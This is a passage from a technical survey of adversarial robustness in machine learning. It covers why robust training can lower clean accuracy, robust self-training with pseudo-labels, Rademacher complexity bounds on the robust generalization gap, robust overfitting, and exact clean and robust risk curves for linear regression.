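A three-dimensional example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows how more correct information can hurt. For a numerical version, let θ* = (1, 0, 1), and let the features be uncorrelated with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), with target 1.

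1. The smallest vector that fits this example is (0, 0, 1). It misses the first weight by 1 and gets the other two right. Clean error weights each squared miss by the variance of its feature, so it equals 1 × 1² = 1.
2. Now add the perturbed input (1, 1, 0). Its target is still 1, so the label is correct. It tells the learner that the first two weights add up to 1.
3. The smallest vector that satisfies both constraints splits this sum evenly and gives (½, ½, 1).
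4. The miss on the first weight has halved, but there is a new miss of ½ on the second, whose feature varies far more. Clean error is now 1 × ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75.

The learner did become more robust, since adding (1, 1, −1) to any input no longer changes its prediction. This perturbation is large, but the argument doesn't depend on its size. In exchange, the learner's error grew in a direction that the data had not fixed.

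In general, let v be the part of θ* that the added data reveal and w the part that remains unknown. With Σ the covariance of the inputs, clean error falls by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term, which is never negative, measures the benefit of fitting more of the truth. The added data raise clean error when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so clean error rises by 1.75.

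The harm cannot occur if Σ is the identity, because v and w are orthogonal and the second term vanishes. The norm that the learner minimises then weights all directions as the test error does. The harm also cannot occur once the examples span the whole space, because they then determine the solution completely and the choice of norm no longer matters. In this account, the trade-off comes from a poor match between the norm and the data.

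Raghunathan and colleagues also give an example in which the true function is a staircase. A smooth spline fitted to a few points is almost a straight line, which is a good overall fit. Adding perturbed copies of the training points forces the spline to be flat around each one, and the smoothest curve that does this swings away from the staircase where inputs are rare. They prove that clean error can rise by a large amount only when the true function is more complex than the ordinary fit, as it is here.

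Neural networks are not minimum-norm linear models, so the account applies to them only by analogy. It predicts that the loss of clean accuracy will shrink as labelled data grow, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues. The extra clean error was largest for the smallest training sets and remained with all 50,000 images. This trend fits any explanation based on scarce data, so it is better evidence for the general claim that scarce data causes the loss than for the minimum-norm mechanism.

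### Pseudo-labels and robust self-training

If too little data is the problem, unlabelled data may be enough to fix it. Robust self-training has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier robustly on both sets.

The method relies on ordinary classifiers being accurate, though fragile, so most pseudo-labels are right. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a general reason to expect unlabelled inputs to help:

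robust error ≤ clean error + P(some allowed perturbation changes the prediction).

Only the first term involves labels. The second is at least as large as the boundary error, because it also counts unstable predictions that were already wrong before any perturbation. The inequality does not give the number of unlabelled inputs a learner needs to make the second term small on new data.

In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues start with just enough labels for a clean error of at most a third. A wrong pseudo-label reverses an input's contribution to the average, so the average over all pseudo-labelled inputs still points along μ but is about a third as long as it would be with correct labels. With enough inputs, the noise averages out. Their proof needs 72 times as many inputs as their bound for labelled data, but this factor does not grow with the dimension. *Are Labels Required for Improving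 Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single label and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs suffice if σ is small enough. The method of Zhai and colleagues needs on the order of d unlabelled inputs. It finds the direction in which the inputs vary most and uses one label to decide which end is positive.

These proofs depend on the inputs forming two clusters that match the labels. For real images, Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn. They chose the pictures with a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes and reject everything else, so the selection also used label information. Raghunathan and colleagues reused these pictures and compared several methods at 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

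| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
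| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Robust self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy for both training losses. The fairest comparison is between methods that use the same images. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them (from 96.4% to 91.8%). Scarce data seem to account for a good part of the drop, but this experiment does not explain the rest.

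Robust consistency training, in the last row of the table, uses the same extra images but no pseudo-labels. It only trains the model to keep its predictions the same under attack, and its clean accuracy is the lowest of any method in the table. This helps to show that the extra images raise clean accuracy only when they are paired with the ordinary classifier's predictions.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a matching result for their linear model. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the learner chooses the weights that fit the labelled data, give the same prediction under every allowed perturbation, and otherwise keep predictions as close as possible to the ordinary classifier's. Its clean error is then never higher than the ordinary classifier's, and its robust error equals its clean error. In the three-dimensional example, the weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1). The unlabelled inputs show that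 the second feature varies more, so the learner puts little weight on it, and clean error falls from 1 to 0.09.

Most of the benefit of extra data for robust training comes from the images rather than their labels, at least when a few thousand labels are enough to train a fairly accurate ordinary classifier. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, by hiding the labels of its 531,000 extra images. Robust training on the 73,000 core images alone gave 94.7% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, and using their true labels instead gave 97.5% and 86.4%. Uesato and colleagues kept only 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% after adding 32,000 unlabelled images, and 55.5% with true labels for all of them. Unsupervised fine-tuning,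 discussed later, uses no labels and instead takes a pretrained encoder's embeddings as the targets.

### When more data lower clean accuracy

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, dispute the assumption that more data always help. They study a Gaussian mixture with a linear loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, and limit every weight to between −W and W. Their theorem describes three regimes for the clean loss of a robustly trained model:

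- Against a weak adversary, with ε well below the class means, each additional example lowers the loss.
- Against a medium one, with ε just below the means, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again.
- Against a strong one, with ε at or above the means, the loss rises with every example after some point.

The middle regime is doubtful, because the training problem has an exact solution that does not show it. For each feature, let u be the average of y·x over the training examples. The attack subtracts ε times the size of the weight, so the best weight is W or −W, matching the sign of u, if |u| is greater than ε, and zero otherwise. For a feature with mean μ, the expected weight as a share of W is

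Φ( √n·(μ − ε)/σ ) − Φ( −√n·(μ + ε)/σ ).

Clean loss falls as this share rises. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the values that Min and colleagues use in their simulations, the shares are:

| Examples | Ordinary training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| 16 | 95% | 84% | 58% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 69% | 1% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |

For every budget below the mean, the share rises steadily with n. It does fall temporarily if the learner gives a feature with |u| below ε a full-sized weight of the wrong sign instead of zero, so the theorem may depend on a mistake.

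The table shows that more data can at first widen the gap between ordinary and robust training. At ε = 0.5, the gap is about 1 point with one example, 11 points with sixteen and 1 point with a hundred. Ordinary training needs few examples to establish that the feature is useful, while robust training needs more to establish that the feature is strong enough to survive an attack. A rise and fall like this would reconcile the findings of Tsipras and colleagues with those of Raghunathan and colleagues, which seem opposite.

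More examples do hurt in the strong regime, where ε exceeds the mean. The most robust classifier there ignores the feature, and more examples make the learned classifier more likely to ignore it too. The linear loss exaggerates the damage because it penalises small weights even when the predictions are right, but Min and colleagues find the same effect with the 0-1 loss in a two-dimensional model.

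That model places a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ in each of N columns. The classifier is a step function that labels points above it positive and points below it negative. In columns with no training data, it stays at height zero and labels both points correctly. Training on a positive point lowers the boundary in that column to μ − ε to protect the point. If ε is more than 2μ, the boundary passes below the column's negative point and misclassifies it, so each new column in the training set adds an error.

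In both models, an attacker this strong can make positive and negative inputs indistinguishable. The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy therefore comes from the data distribution and would remain even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues instead assume that one function has no clean or robust error, so the two results do not contradict each other. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding images has so far raised the clean accuracy of robust networks, so the strong-attacker case does not describe that benchmark as a whole.

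## Rademacher complexity bounds on the robust generalization gap

The sample sizes derived for the Gaussian model hold only for that distribution. Statistical learning theory offers bounds that hold for every distribution, though they are usually much looser. These bounds limit the robust generalization gap, the difference between a classifier's robust performance on its training data and on new data. The gap is about 49 points for the CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues cite.

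### How well a class fits random signs

Toss a fair coin for each of the n training examples z_i and record the result as σ_i = +1 or −1. Then find the function in a class H whose values line up best with these signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H is the average quality of the best match:

Rad(H) = (1/n) · E_σ[ sup over h in H of Σ_i σ_i·h(z_i) ].

If H contains a single function, the complexity is 0, because the random signs average out. If the functions take the values −1 and +1 and H can produce every pattern of these values on the sample, the complexity is 1. A class that fits random signs this well can also fit chance patterns in a training set, so a low training loss is weak evidence of a low loss on new data.

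Let the loss ℓ lie between 0 and 1, let R_n(f) be the average training loss, and let ℓ∘F be the class of functions that map an example (x, y) to ℓ(f(x), y). With probability at least 1 − α, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2·Rad(ℓ∘F) + 3·√( ln(2/α) / (2n) ).

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. With 50,000 examples and α = 0.01, it is about 0.02.

The theorem holds for any loss in this range, including the loss at the worst allowed perturbation. Writing ℓ_ε for that loss gives

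R_ε(f) ≤ R_ε,n(f) + 2·Rad(ℓ_ε∘F) + 3·√( ln(2/α) / (2n) ),

where R_ε,n(f) is the average robust training loss. Rad(ℓ_ε∘F) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

A large adversarial complexity allows a large gap between robust training and test performance. It does not by itself imply that robust training lowers clean accuracy, which does not appear in the second inequality. Up to constants, the complexity matches the largest gap of any function in F, and the classifier that training finds may have a much smaller gap.

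### Linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack

Let F contain the linear classifiers whose weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, and let 1/p + 1/q = 1. (Here p describes the weights, while the attack uses the ℓ∞ norm.) If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the margin, its complexity is at most L times that of the margins, so it is enough to study the margins. As shown earlier, an attack lowers each margin by ε‖w‖_1. Writing F_ε for the class of attacked margins, Yin and colleagues prove that

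max( Rad(F), c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n ) ≤ Rad(F_ε) ≤ Rad(F) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n

for some constant c between 0 and 1.

For the upper bound, the sum of the attacked margins, each multiplied by its random sign, is ⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖_1, where u = Σ σ_i·y_i·x_i and s = Σ σ_i. Its maximum over w is at most the maximum of ⟨w, u⟩ plus the maximum of −εs‖w‖_1. The first gives the ordinary complexity. The second is maximized by w = 0 when s is positive and by the w with the largest ℓ1 norm when s is negative. That w has equal weights and ‖w‖_1 = W·d^(1/q). Since |s| averages at most √n and s is negative at most half the time, the attack adds at most εW·d^(1/q)/(2√n).

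This is half the term in the theorem. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, obtain the smaller constant and also give a cleaner proof of the lower bound. Reversing every random sign does not change their distribution, and the class contains −w whenever it contains w. The expressions

⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖_1,  ⟨w, u⟩ + εs‖w‖_1  and  −⟨w, u⟩ + εs‖w‖_1

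therefore all have the same average maximum. Adding the first two cancels the attack, so the adversarial complexity is at least Rad(F). Adding the last two cancels ⟨w, u⟩ and leaves at least εW·d^(1/q)/(2√2·√n). (The original proof by Yin and colleagues replaces ‖w‖_1 with a simpler expression that is wrong when εs is larger than some coordinate of u in absolute value. The theorem itself survives.)

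How much the dimension matters depends on the constraint on the weights. With an ℓ1 constraint, q is infinite and d^(1/q) = 1, so the dimension drops out of the added term. With an ℓ2 constraint the factor is √d, and with an ℓ∞ constraint it is d itself. For a general ℓr attack, Awasthi and colleagues find a factor of

max( 1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) ).

ℓ2-bounded weights therefore incur no such factor under an ℓ2 attack. They suggest penalising the dual norm of the weights, which always makes the factor 1.

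Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, independently derived a similar upper bound, with an added term of εM/(2√n), where M is the largest dual norm of any w in the class. This term can depend on the dimension d through M, which can be as large as W√d if only the ℓ2 norm is constrained. They also bound how much the attack increases the training loss. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the increase is at most ε times the dual norm of w, multiplied by the share of training examples whose margin under attack is below 1. The increase is therefore zero if every training example keeps a margin of at least 1 under attack.

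### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with linear classifiers. They used only 1,000 random training images to make the gap easier to see, and repeated each setting ten times. Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the robust generalization gap, and stronger penalties reduced it more. The same penalty also reduced the gap for a four-layer network trained with PGD on all the training images. But they measured the gap, not robust test accuracy, and a penalty can also shrink the gap by making a classifier worse on its training images.

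A second experiment varied the dimension by using 196-pixel and 3,136-pixel versions of the images alongside the 784-pixel originals. Each image kept the same ℓ2 length at every size. The gap grew with the number of pixels, which is consistent with the theorem.

The larger images, however, contained no more detail than the originals. Each pixel of value a became four pixels of value a/2, while the attack budget stayed the same. For a linear classifier, moving all four by ε has the same effect as moving the original pixel by 2ε, so enlarging the images this way is equivalent to doubling the budget on the originals. The experiment confirms that the ℓ1 norm of the weights matters, but it is not evidence that sharper photographs are harder to classify robustly.

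### A 6% increase and a 49-point gap

A factor of √d sounds severe, but the ordinary complexity of images grows with the dimension too. With an ℓ2 constraint on the weights,

Rad(F) ≤ W·√(Σ_i ‖x_i‖_2²)/n = W·ρ·√d/√n,

where ρ is the root-mean-square pixel value. The added term in Yin and colleagues' theorem is εW√d/√n. Dividing one by the other leaves ε/ρ, and the dimension cancels. For ε = 8/255 and pixel values near 0.5, the attack increases the bound by about 6%. With the constant of Awasthi and colleagues it is about 3%. Centring the pixel values around zero would reduce ρ, perhaps to 0.25, and double these percentages.

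An increase of this size cannot explain a 49-point gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy, when the same kind of network has a gap of only a few points after ordinary training. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and the CIFAR-10 network is far from linear. Even for linear classifiers, the theorem is incomplete because it compares the two complexities at the same W.

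Robust training may need larger weights. Suppose the weights are all equal and a typical training image has a clean margin of 2‖w‖_2. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 lowers that margin by ε√d‖w‖_2, or 1.74‖w‖_2, leaving only 0.26‖w‖_2. The weights would have to be 7.7 times as large to restore the original margin under attack, and the whole complexity bound grows in proportion to W. In this example, the attack increases the bound far more by requiring larger weights than by the 6% it adds directly. The size of this indirect effect on real data depends on the margins that a robust classifier can reach, which the theorem does not determine.

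### Surrogate losses for neural networks

For networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let r limit the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The adversarial complexity is then at least

c·r·(ρ + ε)·√(d/n).

They contrast this √d with an earlier bound for ordinary training whose explicit dependence on the dimension is only logarithmic. But that bound also contains the total length of the data, which grows as √d when pixel brightness stays the same. In the lower bound, the attack term is again only ε/ρ of the ordinary term, or about 6%.

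Upper bounds are harder to prove, because the worst perturbation of a network's input has no simple formula. Khim and Loh replace the robust loss with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Their "tree transform" lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each path from the input to the output. This can greatly overstate the attack's effect. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0, but under the tree transform the attacker can lower x by ε in the first term and raise it by ε in the second, which changes the output to −2ε whenever x is at least ε.

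For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a different replacement, based on a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. With an ℓ1 constraint on the first layer's weights, their bound has no explicit factor of d.

Such surrogate losses give valid limits on robust test risk:

robust test risk ≤ surrogate test risk ≤ surrogate training risk + complexity term.

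Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that surrogate bounds do not limit the robust generalization gap. Suppose a network's robust training risk is 4%, its surrogate training risk is 60% and the complexity term is 5%. The surrogate bound guarantees a robust test risk of at most 65%, so the robust generalization gap could be as large as 61 points. The complexity term limits only the gap between the surrogate's training and test risk, and adversarial training does not minimise the surrogate.

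Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem for networks with one hidden layer by bounding the complexity of the true robust loss, but their bound contains a factor of about √(d·k·ln 36), where k is the number of hidden units. With 100 units and CIFAR-10 images, this factor is about 1,000, while the √n that divides it is only about 224 for 50,000 images. They also outline a way to replace the factor with counts of the ways the attacked inputs can switch the hidden units on and off, but they can bound those counts only under further assumptions.

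### A bound for deep networks

Xiao and colleagues prove the first bound on the true robust loss for networks of any depth. Their proof approximates the class of networks with a finite set, called a cover, so that every network's loss is close to that of some network in the set. The size of the smallest cover gives an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity.

The obstacle is that two networks with similar weights may have different worst perturbations. Standard arguments compare networks on the same inputs, and here each network comes with its own. Xiao and colleagues solve this with a short lemma. Let h₁ and h₂ be the losses of two networks as functions of the perturbed input, and let x₁ and x₂ be the points where each is largest. Suppose h₁(x₁) is the larger of the two maxima. Since h₂(x₁) cannot exceed h₂(x₂),

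h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) ≤ h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₁).

The robust losses of the two networks therefore differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at the single point x₁. If the weights are close, that difference is small, so a fine enough grid over the weights of every layer also covers the robust losses.

For a network with l layers, the resulting bound is of order

(B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)·M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n.

B is the largest input norm, h is the size of the largest layer (counting the input), and M_j is an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). This form holds for ℓp attacks with p ≤ 2. An ℓ∞ attack adds a factor of √d.

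Xiao and colleagues compare the bound with one for ordinary training that lacks the factor h, and conclude that part of the larger robust gap is inherent in adversarial training. However, only the increase from B to B + ε is clearly due to the attack. The factor h comes from covering all the weights and remains when ε = 0, and it does not appear in their lower bound, which is of order (B + ε)·M₁M₂⋯M_l/√n.

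The measurements are more revealing. Xiao and colleagues trained a VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks at 8/255:

| Training | Clean error, training images | Clean error, test images | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 26.34% | 0.02% | 58.92% |

The ordinary network has no robust generalization gap because it misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets. The adversarially trained network has a gap of 58.9 points. Its clean accuracy is 15.9 points lower than the ordinary network's on new images but no lower on training images, a pattern Yang and colleagues also found.

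Among 88 trained VGG networks, the adversarially trained ones consistently had larger weights relative to their margins, as the linear example above would suggest. Xiao and colleagues argue that the larger weights explain both the robust gap and the worse clean accuracy, since the ordinary Rademacher complexity bound also grows with the weights, but their evidence is a correlation. The computed bounds exceed 10⁹, while an error rate cannot exceed 1, so they do not predict the size of either effect.

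Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights by penalizing their squares, narrowed the robust gap but raised the training error. At the highest setting in one series of tests, the gap almost vanished because the network had learned nothing. Its training and test errors were both 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Robust learning from outside the class

An older measure of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues cite a result showing that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough examples, the classifier with the fewest training errors does almost as well as the best one in the class, whatever the distribution.

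*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this simple strategy can fail under attack. Take m positive inputs so far apart that their allowed perturbations do not overlap. For each subset of these inputs, the class contains one classifier, which labels everything positive except one perturbed version of each input in the subset. No two classifiers label the same point negative. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. But each classifier is vulnerable at exactly the inputs in its subset, so all 2^m patterns of robust errors on the m inputs are possible.

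They use this idea to build a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A proper learner must return a classifier from the class. For every such learner and sample size, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero robust error, but the classifier the learner returns has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

An improper learner may return a classifier outside the class. In the construction with m inputs, a majority vote among any three classifiers labels every point positive, because no two of them are negative at the same point, so the vote is robust everywhere. Montasser and colleagues' general method also takes a majority vote, among classifiers fitted robustly to small subsets of the data, and it works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed perturbations. Their bound on the number of examples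 can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 result removes this exponential dependence.

They also improve a bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour for attackers with a finite number k of options. The earlier bound grows roughly in proportion to k, and the new one grows roughly as log k. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 has at most 17 choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so k can be as large as 17^3,072, but its natural logarithm is at most about 8,700.

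A large Rademacher complexity therefore does not prove that robust learning is impossible, or even that it needs many examples. It may only mean that minimising the robust training loss is a poor way to learn. Adversarial training is a proper method, since it always returns a network of the chosen architecture. Whether this restriction contributes to the gap on CIFAR-10 is unknown, because the hypothesis class in the proof is artificial and does not resemble a neural network.

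### Robust overfitting

The gap also depends on when training stops. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving, or at least does not get worse, as a network fits its training set more closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the robust training loss kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks:

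| Dataset | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
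| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best checkpoint. The final ImageNet figure under ℓ∞ is also noisy, with a spread of about 9 points over the last five epochs. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the larger drops.

Part of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training came from comparing a TRADES network stopped early with a fully trained network from the plain method. The reported robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. Rice and colleagues matched it by stopping plain adversarial training at the right moment. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

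A complexity bound for a fixed class can't explain the 8-point drop in robust accuracy between epoch 100 and the end of training, because the bound has the same value at both points. A bound based on the trained network's weights could change, but such bounds for deep networks are far too loose to reveal a difference of this size. Since the data and architecture stay the same, the drop comes from the training procedure and is avoidable.

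Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline more gradual, and their best results were worse. Changing the size of the network did not prevent overfitting either. Penalties on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the weights, which the complexity bounds motivate, did no better than early stopping. Neither did two common ways of altering the training images, masking out a patch and blending pairs of images. Only adding unlabelled images did better. Robust test accuracy then varied wildly from epoch to epoch, even late in training, but at some epochs it was higher than with early stopping alone.

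## Exact trade-off curves for linear regression

A model's robust risk can be far below its complexity bound, so a method with a smaller bound can still have a higher risk. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Javanmard and colleagues calculate the clean and robust risks directly. Their results hold in the proportional limit, where the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed sampling ratio κ = n/d. In this limit, the trained model's risks converge to fixed values even though the training data are random, and the formulas for those values contain no unknown constants.

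### Clean and robust risk of a linear predictor

Each input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, and its target is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ plus normal noise. The predictor is ⟨x, θ⟩, the loss is squared error, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. Javanmard and colleagues divide both risks by d to keep them finite. Let σ² be the noise variance divided by d, and V² the squared length of θ₀ divided by d.

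The residual y − ⟨x, θ⟩ is normal with mean zero. Its variance comes partly from the noise and partly from the error in the weights, so

clean risk = s², where s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/d.

As shown earlier, the attacker can increase the size of any residual by ε‖θ‖. Let a = ‖θ‖/√d. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so squaring the enlarged residual and averaging gives

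robust risk = s² + ε²a² + 2√(2/π)·ε·a·s.

### The Pareto curve shrinks the true parameter

Both risks depend on θ only through its length and its distance from θ₀. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing in the same direction as θ₀ is closest to θ₀. Every Pareto-optimal predictor therefore has the form θ = cθ₀, with c between 0 and 1. The table shows the risks for V = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

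| Shrinkage factor c | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true parameter) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52 (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 (always predicts zero) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, the true parameter does slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the input. Shrinking the true parameter slightly, by multiplying it by a factor c just below 1, helps a lot, because clean risk rises only with the square of 1 − c while robust risk at first falls almost in proportion to 1 − c. The first 10% of shrinkage adds 0.01 to the clean risk and removes 0.11 from the robust risk. Reducing c from 0.6 to 0.52 adds 0.07 to the clean risk and removes less than 0.01 from the robust risk. For attack budgets above about 0.89, the most robust linear predictor is zero.

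No amount of data can remove this conflict, but it affects only the size of the predictions. All the Pareto-optimal predictors with c > 0 are multiples of the same vector, so they agree on the sign of every prediction. If only the sign mattered, as it does for a classifier, there would be no trade-off. This fits the earlier result that balanced Gaussian classes show no conflict under ℓ2 attacks.

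The conflict also depends on the noise. If σ = 0, the true parameter minimizes both clean and robust risk for any budget up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. This noiseless case later serves as a model of fine-tuning.

### Replacing a random matrix with two random vectors

With finite data, adversarial training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ( |y_i − ⟨x_i, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖ )².

The solution has no simple formula and depends on every entry of the n × d data matrix X. Javanmard and colleagues find its limiting behaviour by rewriting the problem so that almost none of X remains in it.

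Let z = (θ − θ₀)/√d be the scaled error in the weights and ω the noise divided by √d. The scaled residuals are then v = ω − Xz. Treating this equation as a constraint, with a multiplier u_i for each example, turns training into a problem of the form

min over z and v, max over u, of uᵀXz − uᵀω + uᵀv + L(v, z),

where L is the adversarial loss and some scaling factors are left out. This may look like a step backwards, since the closed form for the attack had just removed a maximum and the multipliers bring one back. The benefit is that X now appears only in the term uᵀXz.

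The convex Gaussian min-max theorem applies to exactly this kind of problem. It lets one replace uᵀXz with

‖z‖·gᵀu + ‖u‖·hᵀz,

where g and h are independent vectors of n and d standard normal numbers. If n and d are both 1,000, then 2,000 random numbers take the place of a million. An inequality proved by Gordon in 1988 already related the two problems in one direction. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi showed in 2015 that the relation is tight when the problem is convex in z and concave in u. Both problems then have the same limiting value, and their solutions have the same limiting length ‖z‖.

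Ordinary least squares, which minimises ‖ω − Xz‖, shows why the new problem is easier. After the replacement, only the length α of z matters, because the best direction for z is simply that of h. For large n and d, the quantity to minimise is

√n·√(σ² + α²) − √d·α.

Setting its derivative to zero gives α² = σ²/(κ − 1). The clean risk is therefore σ² + α² = σ²κ/(κ − 1), which is 2σ² at κ = 2 and grows without limit as κ falls towards 1.

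The adversarial loss is harder to analyze because it combines the absolute residuals with the length of θ. The final problem has five scalar unknowns: the error α, the length β of the multiplier vector, a variable γ that comes from the term ε‖θ‖, and two variables, τ_g and τ_h, used to rewrite lengths in terms of their squares. The problem is convex in α and τ_g, concave in the other three, and has a unique solution that can be computed quickly. The solution gives the limits of ‖θ − θ₀‖ and ‖θ‖, which are all the risk formulas need. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, models trained by gradient descent came close to the predicted curves. The same method gives exact accuracies for linear classifiers, which the next section covers.

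### Why scarce data reverse the effect on clean risk

Solving the limiting equations for V = σ = 1, with a budget of 0.5 in both training and testing, gives these risks:

| κ | Clean risk, ordinary training | Clean risk, adversarial training | Robust risk, ordinary training | Robust risk, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 4.42 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
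| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Unlimited data | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |

(At κ = 0.5 many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and ordinary training here means choosing the shortest.)

At κ = 2, adversarial training greatly reduces both clean and robust risk. At κ = 10, it still lowers the robust risk but raises the clean risk. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in neural networks.

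Javanmard and colleagues attribute the reversal to regularisation. The term ε‖θ‖ in the training loss penalises long weight vectors. When data are scarce, noise in the targets makes the fitted vector too long. At κ = 2, ordinary least squares returns a vector about 1.4 times as long as θ₀, so shrinking it removes more error than it adds. When data are plentiful, the fitted vector is already close to θ₀, and shrinking it mostly adds error.

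They also work out how clean risk changes when the training budget is very small. For κ > 1 it is

σ²κ/(κ − 1) − ε · 2√(2/π)·σ³κ^(3/2) / ( (κ − 1)²·√(σ² + V²(κ − 1)) ),

plus terms of order ε². The second term is always negative, so a small enough budget lowers clean risk at any finite κ above 1. But the benefit soon becomes tiny. With V = σ = 1, the initial slope is −3.2 at κ = 2, −0.20 at κ = 10 and −0.016 at κ = 100. At κ = 10, clean risk starts to rise again at a budget of around 0.15, having fallen only from 1.11 to about 1.10.

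The improvement with scarce data is relative to ordinary training, which has no penalty on the size of the weights. Any penalty that shrank the weights would have a similar effect, so the improvement is not evidence that robustness itself helps clean accuracy.

As κ grows, the curve traced by adversarial training approaches the Pareto curve. Javanmard and colleagues prove that in the limit of unlimited data, every point on the Pareto curve corresponds to some training budget. No linear predictor improves on these points, so the trade-off that remains in this model is not caused by the training procedure.

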